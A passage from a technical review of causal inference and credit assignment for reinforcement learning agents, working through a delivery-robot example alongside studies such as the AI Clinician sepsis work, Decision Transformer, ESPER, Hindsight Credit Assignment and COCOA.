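The attack tests also alter up to 30 steps together, so they do not measure the effect of any single step. And they start from an agent that mostly wins, whereas people usually want to explain a failure. Guo and colleagues came closer to that by replaying lost games ten times each, with random actions at five consecutive important steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they saved the states and the new actions, and the agent used those actions if it met the same states again. Its win rate rose by 1 to 3 points in the three games. Each winning replay is evidence that different actions could have led to a win, but the small overall gain suggests that few of these corrections carried over to new games.

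EDGE had more success with a runner that kept losing to a blocker that deliberately fell over. In the lost games, it gave the highest scores to the steps where the blocker fell. Hiding the blocker from the runner at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 points for steps chosen by the other methods. This gain is good evidence that seeing the blocker fall was one of the causes of the losses. The scores alone would not have shown this, since they could equally have marked the point at which the runner was already losing.

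Other methods don't use an outcome predictor. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) scores a step by what would have followed a different action, which requires knowing the agent's policy and the environment's transition probabilities. Mask networks learn which steps matter by acting in the environment. Some researchers ask a language model to read the log and name the decisive step. Someone who has only the log can compute scores with EDGE or the Deep State Identifier, but can't run the interventions that would show whether the chosen steps affected the outcome.

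## Estimating the effect of an action from the log alone

An analyst who can't rerun the agent can still estimate the average effect of an action if the log meets the conditions of exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Zhang also requires the first two. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2022) states all three for a treatment $A$, recorded characteristics $L$ and an outcome $Y$. For an agent, $A$ is the action and $L$ is the recorded situation in which the agent took it. $Y_a$ is the outcome that would have occurred under action $a$.

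| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | $Y_a \perp A \mid L$ | In the same recorded situation, the choice of action is unrelated to how well the episode would have gone under either action |
| Positivity | $P(A{=}a \mid L{=}l) > 0$ | Each action in the comparison has some chance of occurring in every situation $l$ that arises |
| Consistency | $Y = Y_a$ if $A = a$ | The action is well defined, so making the agent take it would lead to the same outcome as when the agent chose it |

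Exchangeability holds if $L$ includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. No calculation on the log can confirm this, though you can check positivity with simple counts.

Consistency can fail when one label covers several different actions. Olarte Parra and colleagues give the example of a comparison between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy that doesn't specify the drugs or the schedule. For the delivery robot, "calling for help" might bring a passing visitor or a technician with a trolley. If the log doesn't record which one came, the estimated effect applies only to the mixture of helpers in that log.

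### Why an agent's log can be better than a hospital's

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes experienced doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe underlying condition. This is the same kind of confounding as in the HIV records, but an analyst can't adjust for the doctors' intuition because nobody recorded it.

An artificial agent's policy computes the probability of each action from its input, and a random draw then selects one. If the log stores the complete input, including any memory carried over from earlier steps, the draw is the only other influence on the action. Because the draw is unrelated to how the episode would have gone under each action, exchangeability then holds by design.

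This is true even when the log omits features of the environment. In the version of the robot example with crowded corridors, the log doesn't record the crowds, but the robot decides whether to call based only on the state of the route. Among blocked routes, the corridors are therefore crowded equally often with and without a call. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues likewise distinguish cases where an agent sees only part of the state from hidden confounding, which arises only if something unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome.

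Real systems can lose this advantage. If a person overrides the agent, or separate software blocks some of its actions, the log must also record what the person or software responded to. Many logs also store the chosen actions without their probabilities, which the analyst then has to estimate.

This advantage applies only to actions. Nobody randomized which routes were blocked, and the robot's action probabilities give no information about what else accompanied a blockage. In the original example, the success rate is 36 percentage points higher on clear routes than on blocked ones, and the whole difference is the effect of the route. In the version with hidden crowds, the corridors are crowded on 75% of blocked routes and 33% of clear ones. Crowds lower the success rate by 12 points, so the log would show a difference of 41 points, 5 of which come from the crowds. Naming a feature of the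 state as the cause therefore requires stronger assumptions than naming an action.

Agent logs often violate positivity more severely than hospital records do. Doctors disagree, so similar patients receive different treatments, but a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the robot always calls for help when the route is blocked and never when it is clear, its log will contain no blocked deliveries without help, however many episodes it records. Olarte Parra and colleagues note a similar difficulty in clinical trials where earlier measurements fully determine whether a patient receives an additional drug.

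The log of a deterministic agent still shows how well the agent's policy works, because positivity is necessary only for the actions and situations the question involves. To compare that policy with another, the analyst needs episodes from other policies, occasional random actions, or a model that extrapolates to cases missing from the log.

### Standardising and weighting

The delivery robot's log meets all three conditions for calls. One way to correct the raw comparison is standardisation, which calculates the success rate separately for each kind of route and then averages over the routes as they occur in the whole log:

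$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a] = \sum_l \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}a, L{=}l]\; P(L{=}l)$$

With help, this gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%. Without help, it gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%. The difference is the true average effect of 14 points, whereas the raw comparison gave −12 points.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer without modelling the outcome. It gives each episode a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the action that the robot took. On a blocked route the robot calls with probability 0.8, so an episode with a call has a weight of 1.25. An episode without a call has a weight of 5, because it also represents four similar episodes in which the robot called.

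| Route | Call for help | Episodes | Weight | Weighted episodes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | 320 | 1.25 | 400 | 200 |
| Clear | Yes | 120 | 5 | 600 | 540 |
| Blocked | No | 80 | 5 | 400 | 120 |
| Clear | No | 480 | 1.25 | 600 | 480 |

After weighting, both groups contain 400 blocked and 600 clear routes, as if the robot had decided at random whether to call for help. The success rates are 74% with help and 60% without.

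If the log stores the action probabilities, weighting needs no model of the environment. Standardisation needs accurate success rates for every kind of situation, which are easy to estimate with two kinds of route but hard with thousands of camera images. If the two methods disagree, at least one of the models behind them is wrong. The answer may still be wrong when they agree, because both methods rest on the same conditions, as Shinozaki and Suzuki point out, and a hidden confounder would bias both estimates.

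### Two decisions in one episode

Suppose the analyst wants to know how often deliveries would succeed if the robot always inspected the route and always called for help. Standardising over the overall mix of routes doesn't work, because inspections change that mix. The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed in the 1980s, instead uses the mix that follows each inspection decision:

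$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{i,c}] = \sum_l \mathbb{E}[Y \mid I{=}i, L{=}l, C{=}c]\; P(L{=}l \mid I{=}i)$$

Here $I$ is the inspection, $L$ is the state of the route and $C$ is the call. After an inspection, 20% of routes are blocked, so inspecting and calling gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Without an inspection, 60% are blocked, so doing neither gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%.

| Plan | Raw success rate | Standardised over all routes | g-formula |
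|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and call | 70.0% | 74% | 82% |
| Inspect only | 77.1% | 60% | 70% |
| Call only | 55.7% | 74% | 66% |
| Neither | 66.4% | 60% | 50% |

Ordinary standardisation corrects the raw rates for the robot calling mostly on blocked routes, but it doesn't count the benefit of inspection, because it assumes the routes would be the same whether or not the robot inspected them. The g-formula likewise recovers the true risks in Shinozaki and Suzuki's hypothetical data set, where the usual adjustment failed to show the benefit of treatment.

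Weighting also works for sequences of decisions, with each episode's weights multiplied together. The robot inspects half the time, so that decision contributes a factor of 2. An episode with a call has a weight of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 if the inspected route is blocked and 2 × 5 = 10 if it is clear. The weighted success rate is again 82%.

The g-formula also works despite the hidden crowds that earlier made inspection look harmful, because crowds don't influence the inspection and influence the call only through the route. Each success rate in the formula is specific to an inspection decision and a state of the route. Averaging these rates over the routes that follow that decision restores the right proportion of crowded corridors.

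In longer episodes, the analyst can't list every possible history. *gfoRmula* (McGrath, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents software for a version of the method that simulates histories instead. The software fits one set of models to predict how the situation changes at each step, given everything that came before, and another to predict the outcome. It then simulates many episodes with actions set according to the plan and averages the results. Reinforcement learning researchers do much the same when they test a policy inside a learned model of the environment. The accuracy of the estimate depends on those models, and small errors can build up over many simulated steps.

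Plans can also depend on the situation. If the robot always inspected but called only when the route was blocked, the g-formula would give 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. Calling on clear routes as well adds 8 percentage points, which someone could weigh against the extra calls.

### Why long episodes need so much data

Weighting becomes unreliable over many decisions because a few episodes receive enormous weights. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision:

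$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 440 episodes with a call have an effective sample size of 286. Suppose the robot makes several deliveries per shift, each on a new route that is blocked with probability 0.4, and the log holds 1,000 shifts. The table shows roughly how much of this log can be used to evaluate each of two plans.

| Deliveries per shift | Always call | Call only when the route is blocked |
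|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 800 |
| 2 | 82 | 640 |
| 5 | 2 | 328 |
| 10 | Less than 1 | 107 |

A logged shift matches the plan of always calling only if the robot made its unusual choice on every clear route. Many more shifts match the other plan, which consists of the robot's usual choices, but even for that plan the effective sample size falls by a fifth with each delivery. A log can therefore support fairly precise claims about policies close to the one that produced it, but we can learn very little from it about a radically different policy.

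The effect of a single step is much easier to estimate than the value of a whole new policy. To estimate how much one call helped, assuming the robot carries on as usual afterwards, we need a weight that depends only on the probability of that call. The later actions need no correction because they were logged under the robot's usual policy. They still add noise to the outcome, but they don't add more weights to multiply.

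Doubly robust estimators reduce the variance by combining a model of the outcome with weights. The model $m(a, L)$ first predicts the outcome of action $a$ for every episode. The weights then correct the prediction using the errors it made in the episodes where the agent did take that action:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y_a] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(a, L_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_i = a\}}{P(a \mid L_i)}\,\big(Y_i - m(a, L_i)\big)\right]$$

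The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{A_i = a\}$ is 1 if the agent took action $a$ in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is called doubly robust because, given enough data, it is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. On the robot's log, an analyst can make each wrong in turn by ignoring the route.

| Predicted success with help | Assumed probability of a call | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
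| 50% if blocked, 90% if clear (right) | 0.8 if blocked, 0.2 if clear (right) | 74% |
| 60.9% on every route (wrong) | 0.8 if blocked, 0.2 if clear (right) | 74% |
| 50% if blocked, 90% if clear (right) | 0.44 on every route (wrong) | 74% |
| 60.9% on every route (wrong) | 0.44 on every route (wrong) | 60.9% |

If the log stores the action probabilities, one of the first two rows always applies, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With a good model, the weights magnify only small errors. Versions for longer episodes apply the same correction at each step. They help a great deal when the model is accurate, but they can't provide information about action sequences that rarely appear in the log.

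### When the log omits the confounder

Now delete the column that records whether the route was blocked. The log then contains only these totals:

| Call for help | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 440 | 268 | 172 |
| No | 560 | 408 | 152 |

If the robot had called for help in every episode, the 440 episodes in which it did call would have ended the same way, with 268 successes. The log doesn't show how the other 560 would have ended with a call, so anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded. The success rate with help is therefore between 268/1,000 = 26.8% and 828/1,000 = 82.8%. If the robot had never called, the 560 episodes without a call would still have had 408 successes, and the outcomes of the other 440 are unknown, so the success rate without help is between 40.8% and 84.8%.

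The lowest possible effect of help is the lowest possible success rate with help minus the highest possible rate without it, which is 26.8 − 84.8 = −58 points. The highest possible effect is the highest rate with help minus the lowest rate without it, which is 82.8 − 40.8 = +42 points. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

For any two actions and a success-or-failure outcome, this range is exactly 100 percentage points wide, because the log records only one of each episode's two possible results. The range also always includes zero, so if there may be hidden confounding, no such log can determine the sign of the effect without further assumptions. This applies beyond the extreme example of the agent on two servers.

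Modest background knowledge can narrow the range. Suppose the staff are sure that the robot tends to call for help on deliveries that are more likely to fail, whether or not it gets help. The 60.9% success rate with a call is then lower than the rate would be if the robot called on every delivery, and the 72.9% without a call is higher than it would be if the robot never called. The effect of calling therefore can't be lower than the raw difference of −12 points. If the staff are also sure that help never causes a delivery to fail, the lower limit rises to zero.

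Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. A common approach limits how far the confounder can shift the odds of an action. Overall, the robot's odds of calling are 440 to 560. Suppose the confounder can at most double or halve those odds for any delivery. Then the share of deliveries that would succeed with help is between half and twice as large among those where the robot didn't call as among those where it did. The same limits apply to the share that would fail with help.

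Of the deliveries with a call for help, 60.9% succeeded and 39.1% failed. Between 30.5% and 80.5% of the other 560 deliveries would therefore have succeeded with help. The overall success rate would be between 44% and 72% if every delivery had help and, by the same reasoning, between 61% and 79% if none did. The table gives the results for other limits.

| Largest change in the odds of a call | Effect of help, in points |
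|---|---|
| None | −12 |
| 1.5 times | −27 to +1 |
| 2 times | −35 to +11 |
| 3 times | −43 to +24 |
| No limit | −58 to +42 |

A hidden factor that changes the odds of a call by about 1.5 times is enough to make the sign of the effect uncertain. The true effect, 14 points, lies outside the table's range for a factor of 2. A blocked route actually raises the odds of a call about fivefold, so an analyst who thought 2 was a generous limit would have excluded the right answer. The log doesn't contain enough information to determine which limit is reasonable, but people who know how the agent works may be able to.

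Hidden confounding becomes a bigger problem over many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) shows that even a little confounding at every step can heavily bias estimates of a policy's value. It then derives bounds on that value for cases where the hidden factor affects only one decision. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, these bounds were narrow enough to confirm some conclusions and overturn others. The method requires knowing which decision the hidden factor could have affected.

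### Proxy variables

A log that omits a confounder may still record a variable correlated with it. Suppose a sensor in the building reports an obstacle on 90% of blocked routes and, by mistake, on 10% of clear ones. Standardising over the sensor reading instead of the route's state gives an estimated effect of help of only 1.7 points. This is better than −12 but still far from 14, because the sensor reports some blocked routes as clear and the robot treats blocked and clear routes very differently.

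If the sensor's error rates are known, the analyst can correct for them. The sensor reports an obstacle in 300 of the 440 episodes with a call. If $b$ of those 440 routes were blocked, then 0.9$b$ + 0.1(440 − $b$) = 300, so $b$ is 320, which is the true number. Repeating this for the successes and for the episodes without a call recovers the whole table. The method fails if the sensor reports obstacles equally often on blocked and clear routes, because the equation then has no unique solution.

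Proximal methods extend this to cases where the error rates are unknown. They use two proxies that are related only through the hidden factor, so the relationship between the proxies replaces the missing error rates. Both proxies must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden factor's possible values. This requires certain tables of probabilities to be invertible, just as the sensor equation had to have a unique solution.

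*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses earlier and current observations as the two proxies. This requires the hidden factor to persist. A patient's general frailty qualifies because it affects many measurements over time, but earlier observations carry no information about the current value of a factor that changes independently at every step.

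They tested the method on a simulated intensive-care patient with four recorded levels of health and an unrecorded risk level, high or low, that influenced the doctor's choices. A policy learned with the correction had an expected return about 1.4% higher than one learned from the uncorrected data. The corrected model also predicted the patient's health more accurately from the second step on. However, four recorded levels can't separate the eight combinations of health and risk as strict invertibility requires, so the theory doesn't clearly cover this example.

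da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a much larger gain, 65% more reward, for a proxy-based method on benchmarks of their own design. How much such a correction improves the results depends on how strongly the designers of the test linked the hidden factor to the actions, so neither figure indicates what to expect from a real log.

### Causal Bellman bounds

Other researchers treat the effect as unknown and calculate bounds on it step by step. They start from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. With hidden confounding, the rewards and next states in the log are wrong for an agent that doesn't see what the original agent saw.

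Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the equation with a lower limit on the value of the best policy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\underline{Q}(s,a) ={}& P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s,a,s')\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big) \\
&+ P(\text{not } a \mid s)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big)
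\end{aligned}
$$

$\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{T}$ are the average reward and the next-state probabilities in the log. The top line covers cases where the original agent took action $a$, for which the log records what followed. The bottom line covers cases where the agent took another action, and assumes the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, and the worst possible next state. For the robot without the route column, the formula gives 0.44 × 60.9% + 0.56 × 0 = 26.8%, the same lower limit as before.

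The formula assumes that rewards have known limits, that there is a fixed set of separate actions, and that the hidden factor is redrawn at random at every step. The proxy method requires the opposite of this last assumption, which may hold for a gust of wind but not for a crowd that stays all day.

Li and colleagues tested their method on 12 Atari games in which a skilled agent saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the skilled agent tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner can't see the opponent, so shots to the centre look better than they are. The new method averaged 1.04 across the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled agent scores 1, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for three versions of the standard method.

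This comparison is limited because each method trained for a million steps, while a standard agent that practised in the partly hidden game began to improve after about three million. The games also break the assumption that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, since an opponent's position carries over from one moment to the next. The method worked anyway, perhaps because it treats every action the skilled agent avoided as potentially disastrous and so stays close to what that agent did.

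Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to agents that have to reach a goal. In one test, a short corridor runs beside lava, and an agent that moves forward in an unfavourable wind is blown into the lava. The expert in the log can feel the wind and waits when necessary, so its forward moves almost never end badly. The learner can't feel the wind. Standard methods learned to take the corridor and reached the goal in fewer than 60% of attempts, while the cautious method took a safe route three times as long and succeeded in 92%.

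For continuous actions, such as steering angles, any exact action has probability zero in the log, so the original limits are useless. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that similar actions in similar situations have similar results. Their method also uses a second set of episodes, which shows the bad states that less skilled behaviour leads to. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot and falling rocks, they also forced some crossings that the expert had refused. The success rate was 82%, compared with 63% for the standard method. This gain can't be credited to the log alone, because the forced crossings are experiments.

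An upper limit can instead be used to guide a new agent's training. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes the best instead of the worst for the actions that the original agent didn't take, then turns the resulting values into extra rewards for the new agent as it practises. The neural network version relies on approximations that don't guarantee a true upper limit. Errors in the limits can slow the learning, but they can't make a bad policy optimal because the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

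Across 18 simulated control tasks with hidden sensor readings, agents with these rewards scored on average 1.29 times as much as agents without them. Two methods that ignored confounding averaged 0.85 and 0.96. An agent with a memory had a higher average, 1.93, because it did extremely well on a few tasks. Its median was 0.89, compared with 1.09 for the new method.

These results show that limits on an action's effect can help an agent act sensibly on confounded data, since a cautious agent needs only a safe choice. The limits are less useful for explanation. Explaining an outcome requires knowing whether the action helped, and the limits still include zero unless another assumption narrows them.

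### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

The best-known real case is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy in records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions.

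The AI Clinician study sorted patients into 750 states using 48 variables, and classed the treatment in each four-hour period as one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It then tested its policy on about 79,000 admissions from a separate database, using a form of inverse probability weighting. By this estimate, the policy was better than the doctors'. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than the doctors gave, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

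Lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is weak evidence on its own that the recommendations help. Sicker patients receive more treatment, and doctors and the AI Clinician may agree most often about patients who need little, so agreement could be a sign of mild illness. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson et al., 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, advises readers of such studies to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Sorting patients into 750 states adds to the problem by discarding recorded differences, so two patients in the same state may differ in severity in ways their doctors could see.

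The guidelines also warn that a large database may hold very little evidence about a new policy. The records cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended combination at each decision, only about one patient in 262,000 would match the policy at all 18. A weighted estimate can then depend on a handful of patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, also challenged the claims by examining what the system recommended for individual patients.

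Later work has addressed parts of this criticism. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, defined four situations in which certain doses would clearly be hazardous. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous doses than doctors gave in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. This result rules out some obvious errors but doesn't show that patients would live longer.

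*Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) reports a randomised trial in 1,563 patients that compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more generous fluids. By day 90, 14.0% of the patients with restricted fluids had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the others, a difference well within the range of chance. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician, which adjusts its advice to each patient, but the results don't support a large average benefit from giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors.

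Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another vasopressor. Many more records can match a policy that only has to time one decision. The learned rule would have started vasopressin earlier and in 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment followed the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. Because doctors gave most patients no vasopressin, the evidence for the rule comes largely from the minority they chose to treat, and the estimate is right only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for that choice.

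## Dividing credit between decisions and chance

An analyst who knows the average effect of every action still has to work out how much each step contributed to a particular outcome. The robot gets a final reward of 1 for a successful delivery, whether it acted well or acted badly and got lucky.

### The advantage as a causal effect

As shown earlier, an action's effect depends on the reference action. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare each action with what normally happens in that state. The effect of action $a$ on the return $G$ is then

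$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s] = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a)$$

This is the advantage. The formula contains no do(...) because Pan and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and that there are no confounders.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an agent that repeatedly chooses between "up", which gives a reward of 1, and "down", which gives 0. Neither choice affects what happens later. The expected return after "up" still includes all later rewards, so it changes whenever the agent's later behaviour changes. The advantage of "up" is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses it in the current state, so later behaviour doesn't affect it. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, they found that advantages also changed less than expected returns as the agent learned.

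Because the advantage compares an action with the agent's normal behaviour, an advantage of zero can mean either that the action made no difference or that the agent would have taken it anyway. If the agent always chooses "up", for example, the advantage of "up" is zero, even though choosing "down" would score one point less.

Pan and colleagues also show how to estimate advantages without first learning values. They assign a number to each combination of state and action, with the constraint that the numbers average zero in each state under the agent's policy. They then fit the numbers so that their sum along each episode is as close as possible to the return. With enough data from that policy, the best-fitting numbers are the advantages. Predictive methods such as RUDDER lack this constraint, so they can give an action credit that belongs to the situation in which the agent took it.

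### Splitting a return into skill and luck

If nothing in the environment is random, the advantages along an episode add up exactly to the difference between its return and the value of the starting state. With chance events, the advantages don't account for the whole difference. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each pick numbers for a lottery ticket, and one wins. The winner's choice led to the prize, but it was no better than the other person's, so the win was luck.

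They treat chance as a second player, called nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature then chooses the next state. Nature's move has an advantage too, which is the value of the state it chose minus the average value of the states it could have chosen:

$$B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s,a]$$

Without discounting, the return is the starting value plus both players' advantages:

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

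Suppose the delivery robot doesn't inspect the route, finds it blocked, calls for help and succeeds. The table shows two ways to divide credit for this success, first relative to the robot's usual policy and then relative to a policy of always inspecting and always calling for help.

| Event | Source | Relative to the usual policy | Relative to always inspecting and calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success at the start | – | 0.676 | 0.82 |
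| The robot doesn't inspect | Decision | −0.072 | −0.16 |
| The route is blocked | Chance | −0.144 | −0.16 |
| The robot calls for help | Decision | +0.04 | 0 |
| The delivery succeeds | Chance | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 |

The robot's decisions lowered its chance of success by 3.2 points relative to its usual policy, and it succeeded because of good luck at the end. If the delivery had failed, the last term would have been −0.5 and the others would have stayed the same. The decisions get the same credit in both cases because an advantage is an average over everything that could happen after the action.

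This split also separates the two effects that RUDDER combined. In the failed delivery from the earlier section, RUDDER gave the step with the call −0.248, which is the sum of −0.288 for the bad news about the route and +0.04 for the benefit of the call.

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up and we can calculate how much of the variation between episodes comes from each source. Over the robot's 1,000 episodes, its decisions account for 4% of the variance in success, blockages for 12%, and luck after the last decision for 84%. The decisions still matter, because always inspecting and calling would raise the success rate from 67.6% to 82%. If the robot did so, every advantage would be zero and all the remaining variation would count as luck, so a small share for decisions doesn't show whether an agent is perfect or consistently bad.

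What counts as luck also depends on what the state includes. If the corridors are crowded and the log doesn't record it, the crowds' effect counts as luck at the end of the delivery. A more detailed log would move that effect to an earlier step.

Pan and Schölkopf estimate both kinds of advantage from logs that any policy may have produced, without needing that policy's action probabilities. However, the answer is unique only if the logging policy could produce every possible transition. The method also has to make nature's advantages average to zero after each action, which requires the probability of each next state. In practice, a neural network learns these probabilities, and errors in them can cause the method to count luck as skill.

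### Why successful episodes are poor teachers

An obvious way to find good decisions is to look at what the agent did when it succeeded, and some methods for training agents from logs do this. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. Given a high target return, it chooses the actions that usually preceded such a return in the log.

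*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that conditioning a model on a desired return can fail however much data the model has. In the paper's example, an agent chooses equally often among three actions. One always returns 1. The other two are gambles with negative average returns, and one of these gives 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. Among the episodes that returned exactly 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third contain this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

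Selecting episodes by their return also selects for the chance events that contributed to it. Every gamble in the selected episodes succeeded, so the gamble looks as safe as the safe action. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained on episodes selected this way can reliably achieve a specified result only if the transition probabilities among episodes with that result match the environment's.

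The delivery robot's log fails this test. When the robot doesn't inspect, the route is blocked 60% of the time, but only 46% of the time in deliveries that succeed. A model trained on the log and asked for a success would copy the action frequencies of the successful deliveries, inspecting in 55% of episodes and calling on 87% of blocked routes and 22% of clear ones. It would succeed in 69% of deliveries, only slightly more than the original 67.6% and well below the 82% that was possible.

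Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved. A neural network assigns the groups so that they help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's response. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the gambling example, the groups could be the three actions, so a lucky gamble would be labeled −2.5 instead of 1.

The table compares ESPER with a model trained on actual returns and with CQL, a method that learns values from a log. A perfect policy would average 1 on each task.

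| Task | Trained on actual returns | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random element | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to contain a lot of chance and ran each method with only three random seeds. They point out that the usual benchmarks hide the problem because they are nearly deterministic. Without chance, repeating the actions from a successful episode produces another success.

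### Hindsight Credit Assignment

Successful episodes do contain useful information if one compares how often the agent took an action before a success with how often it takes that action in general. This is the idea behind Hindsight Credit Assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a success-or-failure outcome, it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

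Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The two success probabilities are $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$, so rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\; V(s)$$

The fraction is called the hindsight ratio. If it is above 1, the action is more common before successes than it usually is, so taking the action raises the chance of success.

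The robot succeeded on 184 blocked routes and had called for help on 160 of them, or 87.0%. Across all blocked routes, it calls for help on 80% and succeeds on 46%. The formula correctly gives a success rate of 0.870/0.8 × 0.46 = 0.5 when the robot calls for help and 0.130/0.2 × 0.46 = 0.3 when it doesn't.

With this method, a single outcome provides information about every action the agent could have taken. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) notes that this could be valuable where trying an action is dangerous or expensive. But the ratio has to come from the log, so the method still requires positivity.

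Bayes' rule doesn't remove confounding either. If an analyst ignores the route, calling seems to reduce the chance of success, as in the raw comparison. The robot called in 39.6% of its successes (268 of 676) and in 44% of all episodes, a ratio of 0.90. Multiplying this ratio by the overall success rate of 67.6% gives 60.9%, the same misleading figure that we get by counting successes among the episodes with a call.

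The ratio also depends on the policy. Suppose the robot has learned to call on 95% of blocked routes, but the analyst still uses the 87.0% from the old log. The ratio is then 0.870/0.95 = 0.92, which makes calling look harmful even though its effect hasn't changed. This problem recurs throughout training because the agent's policy keeps changing. Schubert tested a version that credits actions for reaching particular later states and found that its estimates of the hindsight probabilities lagged behind the policy. With exact probabilities, the method clearly outperformed the standard approach on all his tasks. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make the estimates worse.

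### Crediting rewards instead of states

The original method can also credit an action for making a later state more likely, then add up the rewards received in such states. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues found a flaw in this approach and developed an alternative, COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis).

In the earlier key task, two equally good passages lead to the door. If the left one is muddy, an agent that arrives with muddy wheels must have taken it. The probability of "left" given this state is then 1 instead of the usual 0.5, so the hindsight ratio is 2. The method credits the left turn with making the outcome twice as likely, even though the agent would have reached the door just as well by the right passage.

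COCOA measures how much an action changes the probability of the reward itself:

$$w(s,a,r) = \frac{P(a \mid s, r)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

Half of the successful agents took the left passage, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the contribution $w$ is 0.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if every sequence of actions leads with certainty to a different state, crediting states is equivalent to REINFORCE, an older training method that credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. This is because each later state reveals every action that led to it, so the hindsight probability is always 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The ratio therefore contains no information about whether the action mattered.

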